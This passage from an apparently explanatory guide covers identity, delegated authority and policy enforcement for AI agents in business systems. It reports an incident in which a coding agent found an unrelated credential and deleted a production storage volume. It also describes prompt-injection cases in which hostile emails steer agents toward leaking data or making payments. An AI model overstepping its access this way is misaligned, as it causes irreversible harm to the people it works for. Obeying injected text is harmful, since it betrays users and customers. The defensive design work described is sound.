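3. If the evidence matches the registration, the service issues a signed identity document that expires soon.
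4. The agent presents the document to other software, which checks the signature. The agent collects a new document before the old one expires.

The agent's code therefore contains no lasting secret to steal. The document can be a certificate or a token. An agent that uses a certificate must also prove that it holds the matching private key, so a stolen certificate is useless on its own. A thief could use a stolen token until it expired. Companies can run the whole process with SPIRE, software that implements the standard.

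SPIFFE covers only part of what a connection needs. Aembit notes that SPIFFE does not set what a workload may do or record which person delegated authority to it. Many mail and CRM services do not accept SPIFFE documents directly, so another component has to exchange the document for a token the service accepts.

Attestation also covers only part of an agent. The language model often runs on a supplier's computers, so a check on the shop's server cannot confirm which version of the model produced a tool call. The check would also pass after a successful prompt injection, because hostile text changes what the model reads but not the program.

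Agents on employees' laptops are harder to identify. NIST says they often run under the employee's own account, with all of that person's access, which makes it difficult to maintain a central register. It suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach.

### Why the registry has to refuse unknown agents

A registry that only lists agents doesn't stop unregistered ones from connecting. Suppose someone in marketing builds an agent and gives it a key copied from an old script. The CRM accepts the key, and the agent runs with no owner, review date or agreed purpose. Someone checking the registry would have no way to tell that the agent is missing from it.

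Refusing agents without a current entry requires two technical rules. The identity service issues credentials only to agents with a current entry, and each business system accepts agents only with those credentials. SPIFFE supports the first rule because it gives no identity document to a program that matches no registration. The second rule takes more work because the CRM may also accept old keys and employees' passwords. The shop has to withdraw those keys and restrict which outside applications employees can connect to their accounts. That restriction also covers ready-made agents such as OpenAI's Dots.

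Refusal will sometimes stop legitimate work. If the owner forgets to renew the parcel agent, customers may wait for replies on the first of April. Reminders and a named deputy reduce that risk, and a morning's delay does less harm than letting an agent nobody knows about keep access to customer records for a year.

The registry can cover only the company's own agents. If a customer gives a shopping agent the password to their account with a shop, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says work on identifying consumers' agents is still at an early stage.

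### Whose rights apply when someone asks

An agent with its own identity can still work under two different sets of rights. Suppose a temporary warehouse worker without CRM access asks an agent in the team's chat channel for the phone number of a customer whose parcel has come back.

If the agent acts for the user, it has only that user's rights, and the CRM refuses the request. This avoids most of the confused-deputy problem between colleagues, because nobody can use the agent to reach records they could not open themselves. However, the worker still needs the number and has to find someone with access. The design also works poorly when no user has made a request, such as when the agent checks for late parcels overnight, or when several people with different rights direct it together.

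If the agent has its own standing access to the CRM, it finds the customer's phone number and posts it in the channel. The worker can call the customer at once, and the agent can run the overnight check without using anyone else's login. But the agent has given personal data to someone the company had decided should not have it, and everyone else in the channel can read it too.

Claude Tag, which puts Anthropic's Claude model into shared Slack channels, uses standing rights. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that Claude has its own account in each system, with rights that depend on the channel. An administrator sets a baseline for the workspace and can change it for particular channels, for example by confining the CRM connection to one private channel. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity across all public channels. What it learns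 in a private channel does not appear elsewhere in the workspace.

Claude's actions appear under its own accounts in the connected systems' logs, and an administrator can revoke an identity to end Claude's access everywhere that identity was used. Employees' private documents stay out of the channel because Claude does not use their personal credentials there. In direct messages, however, Claude uses the individual's own connections, and the results carry that person's name.

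However, channel membership can override the company's other access rules. Anthropic says that a member with no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's profile allows it. Administrators can avoid this by limiting the profile to what the least-privileged member may see, and on Enterprise plans they can also choose who may call on Claude. With the profile limited this way, Claude would refuse the warehouse worker's request, but it would also be unable to use the CRM for the support staff in the same channel. Someone also has to check the profile again whenever a new person joins.

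Anthropic gives mixed advice on how much access to grant at the start. It reports that the teams getting the most from Claude grant generous access early and cut it back later, but it also recommends starting with baseline access in a few channels and deliberately adding one grant at a time. For the systems in this guide, only the gradual approach follows the principle of least privilege.

Microsoft describes three ways an agent can work in Microsoft 365. It can act on behalf of a user, with access that lasts for the request. It can act as an application with fixed permissions. Or it can have its own user identity, which lets colleagues add it to Teams chats and share documents with it as they would with a new employee. Microsoft has been testing controls for such agents in a preview of Agent 365 since May 2026.

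An agent with its own user identity starts with access only to what people share with it, which is less than a broad service account can reach. But Microsoft describes this access as persistent and accumulative. A finance manager might forward the agent a salary spreadsheet in March, and the agent might use a figure from it to answer a colleague in June. Microsoft warns that, without guardrails, anyone who can interact with such an agent might get answers based on everything it can access.

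Companies can apply the controls they already use for staff to agents, including labels on sensitive files and barriers between departments. For some of its own agents, Microsoft also removes irrelevant or sensitive material before it reaches the model, so that a sales agent replying to one customer does not have another customer's deal in its prompt. Microsoft does not control how other suppliers' agents behave while running, though an administrator can block those that lack the required controls. Microsoft advises customers to start with public or non-sensitive material.

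For CRM, finance and customer data, it is safer to let an agent act only when both its own permissions and those of the person asking allow the action. Anthropic plans to add this check to Claude Tag. Until a product has it, a company can reserve standing permissions for narrow, unattended jobs and have agents answer questions using the permissions of whoever is asking.

### The case that agents are ordinary applications

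Some people in the industry think separate identities for agents are a mistake. In *Agents are Just Apps*, Johnson (2025), writing for the data-connection vendor CData, argues that companies have safely let applications act for users for years. For example, a user can grant a calendar add-on permission without giving it their password. Johnson sees no reason to treat an agent differently just because a language model chooses its next step.

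If companies give agents their own identities, Johnson expects them to grant broad access so that the agents work, which lets the agents read or change things their users should not. Johnson also expects companies to create hundreds of accounts that nobody can manage. In Johnson's example, someone asks a support agent with a service account on Jira, a system for tracking work, to find and close all open tickets. The agent closes hundreds in seconds, with no record of who asked. Johnson would instead check whether "this app, acting for this user" may perform the action.

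CData sells a product that works this way, but the warning about too many accounts is sound, and it is a good reason to have owners and expiry dates. The Jira example is weaker, because the damage came from the account's broad rights and the missing record of the user, and a company could avoid both faults while giving the agent its own identity. Johnson's test also depends on knowing which application is making the request. OAuth, the standard behind most such permissions, already gives each application an identifier so that a company can block one application without blocking the user.

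Johnson also limits the argument to agents that act for a person or have a person involved. The overnight parcel check has no user whose access rights it could use. Bradshaw's procurement agent, which also worked unattended, went wrong while running under a reused service account, a long-standing practice with ordinary software.

Specialists with no product to sell share part of Johnson's view. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports on a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, and finds that much of the discussion of agents "wasn't particularly new". Standards writers have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades. Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents and what identification means for the people they act for, but does not conclude that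 agents need no identity. An agent's log can reveal a lot about the employee who uses it.

NIST agrees that the problems are old but still concludes that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Many companies told NIST the same in response to a separate request about securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among those that want unique, verifiable identities for agents. Several of them sell identity or security services, so their agreement counts for less than NIST's. The stronger reason to give each agent a separate identity is that a company otherwise cannot stop one agent and leave everything else running. Existing standards can supply most of what separate identities require.

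### Where NIST's project stands

No finished NIST guide yet shows companies how to combine those standards for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to fill that gap. The project would be run at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The concept paper named SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM among the standards it might use. It covered agents inside organisations, including those for office work, security and software development, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

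Much of the paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions, such as which details an agent's identity must include, whether those details should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. SpruceID (2026), an identity vendor, replied that each agent should have a unique identifier and receive capabilities for specific purposes that a person can understand. It would attach the identity to the environment the agent runs in, much as SPIFFE does.

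The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The entry still called the demonstration project "planned". The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), announces a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. NCCoE intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples. A company connecting an agent now can use the existing standards, but it cannot yet cite a NIST guide as proof that its design is adequate.

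### What an identity cannot show

Identity shows which agent acted, but not whether the action was right. If a hostile email gets the parcel agent to send a customer's address to a stranger, the agent still has a valid identity document, the mail system still accepts its token, and the log has the correct agent's name. The logs in the six agencies' procurement example had the same weakness.

Even with the agent's correct name, the shop's investigators couldn't tell why it acted. They would know which account to disable, but not whether the fault lay with the customer's email, the employee's request or the model. They would also need to know who made the request, which run handled it, which model version was in use and what the agent had read beforehand. They could then trace the leaked address to the hostile email and find other runs in which the agent read the same message.

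## Limiting what is delegated to the agent

An agent with its own account still needs someone to delegate authority to it. When a support worker types "sort out this customer's late parcel", the worker delegates some authority, but a refund system can't check a request against that sentence. Unless someone turns the instruction into limits on records, actions and amounts, the agent can do anything its access token permits, which is usually far more than the worker intended.

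### What a complete delegation specifies

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls for every delegation to specify its purpose, its duration, the permitted operations, records and recipients, and how far the agent may pass it on, all in a form that software can check unambiguously. The company must also record who granted the delegation and to which agent. Delegations involving money also need limits on amounts and repetition.

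Suppose the support worker wants the parcel agent to draft refunds of up to $100 on one customer's orders for the next hour. The full delegation might look like this.

| Entry | Refund example | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The support worker on the case | Nobody knows whose rights limit the agent |
| Which agent | The support parcel agent, this run only | Any program with the token can use it |
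| Task | Late-parcel case 4817 | The agent uses the permission for other work |
| Records | This customer's orders | The agent can open every customer's orders |
| Operations | Read an order, draft a refund | Drafting comes bundled with paying or deleting |
| Recipients | The card that paid for the order | The money goes to a stranger |
| Amount | $100 in total | One mistake can cost any sum |
| Number of uses | Up to three drafts | A fault or an attacker repeats the action |
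| End | 3 pm, or when the case closes | The permission outlives the task |
| Passing on | Once, to the shop's refund agent | Other agents acquire the permission unnoticed |

The shop has to decide whether the $100 limit applies to each refund or to the total, because a limit of $100 per refund would allow $300 over three drafts. A limit on the total also requires software to keep a running count, since a token's contents normally stay the same however often the agent uses it.

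The task is the hardest entry to check. Software cannot easily tell whether a refund serves to settle a complaint, but it can require every draft to cite case 4817 and refuse any draft once that case is closed. Ending the permission when the case closes matters because the worker may settle the complaint in ten minutes, and a one-hour token would stay valid for another fifty.

### Effective authority is what four limits have in common

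A delegation is only one of the limits on an agent. Its effective authority, meaning what it may do at this moment, is the intersection of four sets:

effective authority = delegator's rights ∩ authority ceiling ∩ task grant ∩ current policy

The symbol ∩ means "what the sets have in common", so an action has to be in all four. In the refund example, the sets are as follows.

- Delegator's rights: the support worker may issue refunds of up to $250 to any customer.
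- Authority ceiling, the most the agent may ever do, whoever asks: it may read any customer's orders and draft refunds of up to $150, but never issue one.
- Task grant: the delegation in the table above, which began at 2 pm.
- Current policy, the rules in force for everyone at the time: nobody may refund an order that the customer has disputed with their bank.

Each request below assumes that the agent has drafted nothing yet.

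| Request | Worker's rights | Agent's ceiling | Task grant | Current policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an $80 refund at 2.20 pm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Draft a $120 refund | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Issue an $80 refund | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Draft an $80 refund for another customer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Draft an $80 refund at 3.05 pm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
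| Draft an $80 refund on a disputed order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Draft an $80 refund after the worker has left the support team | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |

For amounts, the lowest limit applies, here $100, and nobody can raise it alone. A finance director who asks the same agent for a $5,000 refund is still limited to $150, and a temporary worker with no refund rights does not gain them by asking an agent that has them.

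Software has to apply the rule at each request, as the last two rows show. The agent's token looked the same before and after the worker changed teams, and only a fresh check of the worker's rights would detect the change in rights. A missing set has to count as empty, so an agent with no task grant can do nothing. For unattended work such as the overnight parcel check, the agent's owner can act as the delegator and sign a narrow standing grant.

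When an agent holds two grants at once, each request should be checked against each grant separately and allowed only if a single grant covers all of it. If the agent may read customer A's orders under one grant and write to customer B under another, merging the grants would let it send A's orders to B.

An action inside the intersection can still be wrong. A hostile email could cause the agent to draft a $100 refund for a parcel that arrived on time. This grant would limit the damage to $100 of bad drafts, which a person can reject before any money moves.

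### Why OAuth scopes fall short

Most business systems delegate access through OAuth. An application requests scopes, the user approves them on a consent screen, and an authorisation server issues the application a token with those scopes. The token can also specify the service it is meant for.

A scope such as files.read covers one operation. Surapani and colleagues point out that it does not specify the purpose, the set of documents, who may receive the contents or how many times the application may use it, and that it does not expire when the task is done. If the parcel agent's token has a scope for drafting refunds, the agent can typically draft one on any order the worker can refund. If the shop defined a separate scope for every customer and amount, the list would soon become unmanageable.

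OAuth's designers had in mind apps like a calendar add-on, which does the same few things every day, so a user can judge it once. An agent, however, chooses its steps after the user has consented, and text from strangers may influence what it chooses.

### What Rich Authorization Requests and token exchange add

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has published two extensions that fill some of these gaps. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) replaces the short label with a structured description. In its main example, a bank transfer, the request includes the amount (€123.50) and the payee's name and account number. The authorisation server must reject a request that contains fields it does not recognise. It asks the user to agree to the details and attaches them to the token, and the payment service helps to enforce them.

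The shop could use this format for the refund grant by defining a request type called "refund draft", with fields for the customer, the maximum amount and the card. A single description grants every combination of the items it lists, so one that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" lets the agent read and write both. To let the agent read contacts and write photos but do nothing else, the shop has to send two separate descriptions.

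Each service defines its own request types, so another company's software would not recognize "refund draft". *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), still a draft, proposes a way for applications to look up what a service's types mean. There is also no standard way to tell which of two descriptions allows less. Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example in which "write" includes "read" in one service, while another service might treat them as separate permissions. General-purpose software therefore can't confirm that a new grant is narrower than an old one without knowing the service's rules.

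IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* lets an application acting for someone else exchange one token for another, which it can use at a different service. The standard distinguishes impersonation, where the new token identifies only the user, from delegation, where it identifies both the user and the program acting for them. With delegation, the refund system can record that the parcel agent is drafting a refund for the support worker, whereas with impersonation the log would show only the support worker, as it would with a borrowed login.

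Exchanging a token produces a narrower one only if the authorisation server applies a rule that narrows it, and the shop has to write that rule. Neither extension translates "sort out this customer's late parcel" into an amount, a customer and a time limit, and both work only with services that support them. Where a vendor offers only broad scopes, the shop can keep the broad token in its own software and give the agent a narrower tool, so that checks on each request, rather than the token, enforce the limit.

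### Passing a grant to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, known as sub-agents. In the refund example, the parcel agent reads the customer's email, finds that one $80 order was late and asks the refund agent to prepare the draft.

1. The worker's grant covers the customer's orders, $100 in total, until 3 pm, with one handover allowed.
2. The parcel agent passes on permission for one draft of up to $80 on the late order, until 2.30 pm, with no further handover.
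3. The refund agent prepares the draft. If it tries $95, the refund system refuses, even though the worker's original grant would have covered that amount.
4. The log names the worker, the parcel agent and the refund agent, in that order.

This narrowing is called attenuation. It applies the intersection rule again, with the parcel agent's effective authority in place of the delegator's rights. The refund agent can do only what the parcel agent's authority, the refund agent's own ceiling, the new grant and current policy all allow, so its authority can never exceed the parcel agent's. The refund agent also doesn't need to see the customer's email. If the parcel agent passes on only the order number and amount, any hostile text in the email stays out of the refund agent's prompt.

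Surapani and colleagues describe how delegation can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the condition that the task is read-only. The payment service accepts the call because the sub-agent has its own valid credential, so a payment that nobody authorised goes through with genuine logins at every step.

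Some token formats let holders narrow what a token permits. Any holder of a macaroon, for example, can add a restriction, such as a time limit or a recipient, that nobody can remove. The parcel agent could add "order 3 only, up to $80" before handing the token over. This helps only if the refund system can interpret the restriction, and no shared vocabulary for such restrictions exists yet.

The standards for tracing an agent's request back to a person are also unfinished. Token exchange lets a token list earlier agents, but the standard excludes those names from access decisions, as an IETF draft points out. The refund system could record that the worker's request came through the parcel agent, but could not use that record to refuse a draft the parcel agent had no business requesting. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token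 Exchange*, add that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the list as it grows, and propose some. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the related lack of a consistent way for different kinds of OAuth token to represent an agent acting for someone. These proposals are drafts, so a buyer should ask a vendor what it has built rather than which draft it follows.

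Even in a complete chain, a signature shows only that whoever held the worker's key approved the grant, not that the worker understood or wanted the particular refund that resulted.

### What two 2026 papers established

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, turned the requirement for a human at the start of the chain into a mathematical proof. The authors work at Huawei's research centre in Germany, and their method starts from an access system based on relationships, in which someone may read a document because they own it or belong to a team that does. They leave people's existing permissions alone and add one rule for agents:

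agents allowed = agents active in the record's area ∩ agents with a chain of delegation from a permitted person

An "area" might be a department or a project. Suppose Bob, who may read a folder in the engineering area, delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can read the folder only during that hour and only while it has an active session in that area.

The paper proves that its system lets an agent use a permission only when some person holds that permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations links that person to the agent, and the agent is active in a suitable area. It also proves that adding agents changes nobody else's access. The proof depends on the company setting up the underlying permissions correctly and sending every request through the check.

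The theorem does not prove that each step narrows the grant. In one of the paper's examples, Alice's planning agent uses one sub-agent to read documents and another to change code. A malicious document contains an instruction to push the code live, but the reading agent cannot do so because it has only read permission. However, the core rules as published do not limit a delegation to one kind of operation, so a company would have to add that restriction itself. For the refund agent, the theorem would guarantee that its authority came from someone with refund rights, but not that its limit had been reduced from $100 to $80. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of narrowing to future work.

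The experiments measured speed on artificial versions of Google Drive and Slack permissions, with up to 1,200 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. Each of 13 scenarios ran 1,000 operations on a laptop-class processor. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case, compared with 5.3 without the agent rules. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as it did without those rules, because a minority of checks became much slower. These delays are small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond, so speed is a weak reason to skip the check. The experiments included no working agents and no attacks, so they provide little evidence of how much harm the design would prevent.

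Surapani and colleagues took a broader approach and ran no experiments. They reviewed 89 sources and drew up seven requirements:

- a link from every action to a verified chain of people and agents;
- explicit delegation;
- narrowing at each step;
- limits on what an agent can learn by combining sources;
- time limits that follow the task;
- an independent check on each action;
- tamper-resistant records.

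Two of the paper's authors then rated how far ten families of existing technology and three ways of deploying agents meet each requirement, mostly from specifications and product documentation.

The deployment ratings are more useful to a buyer. An arrangement combining OAuth with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, scored "substantial" on explicit delegation but "none" on narrowing. Amazon's Bedrock Agents scored "partial" on explicit delegation and "none" on narrowing, because a sub-agent runs with permissions granted to the main agent's role rather than a reduced share of what the user delegated. An illustrative workflow between two companies scored "none" on all seven requirements. The ratings are the authors' judgements and cover no audited live systems, but a buyer can check narrowing by asking a vendor to show a sub-agent being refused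 something its parent agent is allowed to do.

In one review, no technology did better than "partial" at limiting what an agent can learn by combining sources. An assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts can work out relationships that none of them reveals alone. Listing the permitted records does not prevent this, so the practical defence is to keep the list short and avoid giving one agent several sensitive sources at once.

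Their advice seems too relaxed for a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, where they treat identity and independent checks as essential but explicit delegation and narrowing as less urgent. The PocketOS incident was close to that simple case, with one coding agent and no sub-agents, yet an overly broad credential was central to what went wrong.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix the credential problem in the staging (test) environment by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. The agent searched for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

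Crane had created that token for PocketOS to add and remove web domains, and says nobody at the company knew it could also delete storage. Crane blames Railway's token design. Tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every one was "effectively root", meaning it had full administrator powers.

Railway's account differs. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the token was "account scoped", the broadest kind, with access to everything in every workspace the account belongs to. Narrower tokens existed for a single workspace or project, and a project token could be confined to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Railway's *Public API* documentation also lists three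 types of token, plus OAuth. The company's changelog *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) again describes the credential as a long-lived, account-scoped token found on a developer's machine.

Both versions of events could describe the same token, which Crane created for domain changes and Railway issued with access to the whole account. They conflict over whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token, though Railway's detailed list makes it likely that Crane could have. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not which operations it permits. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live product, a token confined to that environment might still have allowed the deletion. A token limited to domain changes would have prevented it, but neither version describes one, apart from OAuth, which Abdelwahab says offers granular permissions.

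They also differed at first on the damage. Crane's post says PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup and had lost every reservation made since. Railway says it recovered the whole database, and by 30 April Crane had confirmed that the data was back, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Some later descriptions still treat the data as permanently lost. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions made this way.

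When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence, because a model may produce a plausible story after the fact. The sequence of actions is better documented, and it shows a limit of the intersection rule. The rule restricts the grant the agent is meant to use, but a token like this one works for anyone who has a copy. Even a perfect delegation for the staging task would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent could read a file containing a more powerful token. The company has to narrow or remove every credential the agent can reach, including those that people made for other purposes.

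### When nobody knows what the agent will need

The usual objection to narrow grants is that an agent is valuable because nobody has to plan its steps. Ibrahim and Li largely agree. They consider it infeasible to list every action an agent might take, and suggest limiting the records it can reach by reusing the permissions a company already has for its staff. This works well for research and summaries, where an agent might reasonably search a project folder in dozens of ways, but badly where one operation does far more harm than the rest. A limit on records would have let the PocketOS agent do anything to a volume it could reach, including delete it. A sensible compromise is to let the agent choose freely among operations that are easy to undo, and to name explicitly in the grant any operation that pays, sends, publishes or deletes.

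The other approach is to start with narrow permissions and widen them on request, so that the worker judges each request as it arises instead of predicting what the agent will need. Suppose the parcel agent finds that the late order cost $140. Its $100 limit blocks the full refund, so it asks the worker for a higher limit and shows the order, the amount and the reason. The worker can allow one draft of $140 on that order until 3 pm. If the order had cost $200, the agent's $150 ceiling would block the draft even with the worker's approval, and the worker would have to handle the refund personally.

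In the July 2026 version of MCP, a service can refuse a call because the token's scope is too narrow, and the agent's software can then request a broader one. Zehavi proposes a similar signal for Rich Authorization Requests, so that a service can state which details are missing. Surapani and colleagues describe the MCP feature as a partial form of just-in-time authorisation, in which a system grants a permission only when an action needs it. They found no evidence on how widely companies use it.

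Letting the agent ask for more permissions also creates problems. If it asks too often, people approve without reading or click "remember my approval", which turns a narrow permission into a broad one. A hostile email can also trigger a request, and the agent may then give a persuasive but false reason for it. The request should therefore show the worker facts from the order system, such as the price and delivery date, alongside the agent's explanation.

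Some researchers propose that a language model write the initial grant from the user's instructions. This saves effort, but if the same model then works under that grant, anyone who manipulates the prompt may also get wider permissions. A template is safer for common jobs. The shop can approve a "late parcel" grant once, with fixed operations and a maximum amount, and let the worker fill in only the customer and the case number.

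An agent with narrow permissions will also be refused more often, and the PocketOS agent responded to an obstacle by searching for another key. The agent needs an easy way to ask a person for more access, and it should not be able to find other credentials.

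## Enforcing limits outside the model

A $100 limit on refunds is enforced only if software rejects larger ones. Developers often write the limit into the agent's standing instructions instead, because adding a line such as "never refund more than $100" takes seconds. The model reads that line in the same run of text as the customer's email and usually complies. If it doesn't, the refund goes through, because the refund system doesn't receive the instruction. Enforcing the limit outside the model means adding a check that works even when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

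Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need, even when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests across 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool was enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. Attacks on cheaper models are a particular concern because companies tend to use these models for high-volume work such as answering customers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which hostile text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models, though both groups had some bad results.

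Microsoft's July 2026 guidance lists relying on prompts among the common mistakes in setting up agents. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't solve the problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that model-based attack filters failed against attackers who adapted. Enforcing a limit requires ordinary software that gives the same answer to the same request, however persuasive the text that led to it.

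### One tool call, from proposal to log

Two components enforce limits outside the model. Every request must pass through the policy enforcement point, which blocks anything the company has not allowed. The enforcement point sends each request to the policy decision point, which applies the company's rules and returns yes or no.

1. The model writes a tool call with a recipient, a subject and a text. The call goes to a tool gateway, which is the enforcement point here, and not to the mail system.
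2. The gateway adds facts that the model has no say in: which agent is calling, in which run, for which employee and on which case.
3. The gateway sends the complete request to the decision point, which compares it with the policy. It checks whether this agent may send email, whether this recipient is allowed and how many messages the agent has already sent.
4. If the answer is yes, the gateway attaches the credential and passes the message to the mail system, which makes its own checks. If the answer is no, the mail system receives nothing.
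5. The gateway logs the request and the decision in either case.

Each approval has to apply to one exact request. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a design in which the approval carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the recipient, content, caller and session. The component that sends the message recomputes the fingerprint and refuses to send if it differs, or if the approval is too old or has already been used. This prevents an agent from getting approval to write to a customer and then changing the address.

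Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, the role and permissions it used, the record it touched, the action, the user it acted for and the time. Each entry should also carry a shared reference number so that an investigator can follow one request from the agent through the gateway to the mail system. Many companies log only what the model wrote. In the parcel agent's case, that log would show the agent reporting that it had replied to the customer, but not where the message went.

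When the gateway refuses a call, the agent needs a way to continue. In Ma and Schmid's design, the agent gets one of a fixed set of replies, which may suggest a safe alternative such as saving a draft and asking for approval.

If the decision point is down, the gateway should refuse every request, which engineers call failing closed. If it let requests through instead, anyone who could crash the decision point could bypass its checks. Failing closed delays replies to the shop's customers, but the shop can reduce the disruption by running a second copy of the decision point and by letting the agent save drafts that can't be sent until the checks resume.

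### Checking the details of a call

Many agents have no such check. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checks the values the model fills in against a policy before the tool runs. An agent with a refund tool can therefore choose the amount and the recipient, limited only by what the payment service enforces.

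In a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it. The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own decision and enforcement point, because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and 29 more from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again. These are small tests by the tool's author, but they show that a few simple comparisons can stop a call that LangChain would have run.

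Even a simple limit check can fail. An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount above the ceiling, but it let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers treat as neither above nor below any other. The corrected version accepts only a number between zero and the ceiling, and it refuses the payment if the check produces an error.

### A policy for outgoing email

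A policy for the parcel agent could be short enough for the head of support to read and sign. The agent may send an email only if:

1. the case is open and belongs to this run;
2. the only recipient is the address on the case record, with nobody copied in;
3. every order number in the message belongs to that customer;
4. the message has no attachments or images, and any link leads to the carrier's tracking page;
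5. the agent has sent fewer than three messages on the case today.

A message that fails only rule 4 waits for a person. The gateway refuses every other failure, along with any message it cannot check.

Each rule compares something in the message with a record or a count, so ordinary software can apply it. A hostile instruction to forward the last fifty messages to a stranger fails rule 2. Rule 3 is weaker because it would catch another customer's order number but not a description of the order.

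Rule 2 works only if the agent can't edit the address on the case record. Otherwise, a hostile email could get the agent to change the address and then send the message, which would pass the gateway's checks. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. Lists of approved recipients, spending ceilings and similar values should come from people or from systems the agent can't write to.

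Strict lists also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that ran on a different machine from the agent and allowed payments only to known payees. In a simulated bank, agents completed 100% of ordinary tasks without the gateway and 80% with it, because it blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. Both models, which were current in 2026, had already resisted the attack without the gateway, so on this measure it only did harm. It did, however, stop seven tool calls that the models made at the attacker's direction. The test had just 20 attack cases per condition and used an old attack. The shop would have the same problem when a customer asks for a reply at a new address, so it needs an employee who can change the record.

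### Where the check can sit

A tool gateway is one of four common places for the enforcement point.

| Place | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The business system | The exact record and field, and the caller's current rights | What the agent read elsewhere, and where the data goes next |
| A tool gateway | The tool, the details of the call, the task and earlier calls to other systems | Anything the agent does by another route, and what a tool does internally |
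| The network | The destination of each connection, and the content if it can decrypt it | What the request means for the business |
| A sandbox | Files, programs and connections on the agent's machine | What an allowed request does once it reaches another system |

The business system is the hardest of these to bypass, because it holds the data. Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* describes how Salesforce sends all data access through one layer, whether the request comes from a person, another program or an agent. The layer applies rules to record types, individual fields and individual rows, and can mask sensitive values. An agent gets only what those rules allow, however it words the request. This is a vendor's description with no test results, but the principle is sound, and a company can often apply it with settings it already has. However, once the CRM has released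 a customer's address to the parcel agent, it can't determine whether the agent will put that address in an email to someone else.

A gateway can, because both calls pass through it. It is also the natural place to apply what Microsoft calls safe tool binding, in which the company gives the agent a fixed set of approved tools and explicitly lists any high-impact operation it may use. Microsoft advises separate roles or tools for reading and for making changes, so that an agent collecting evidence about a fault can't also attempt a repair. In the failure Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent a read-only role, the job grows to include repairs, and someone grants a much broader role because it's quicker than designing a new one.

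A gateway depends on accurate descriptions of the tools behind it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The gateway would keep approving calls to it. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool carry a description of what data it can send, who receives that data and what the tool changes, and that the company reassess the agent's permissions when the tool's behaviour changes.

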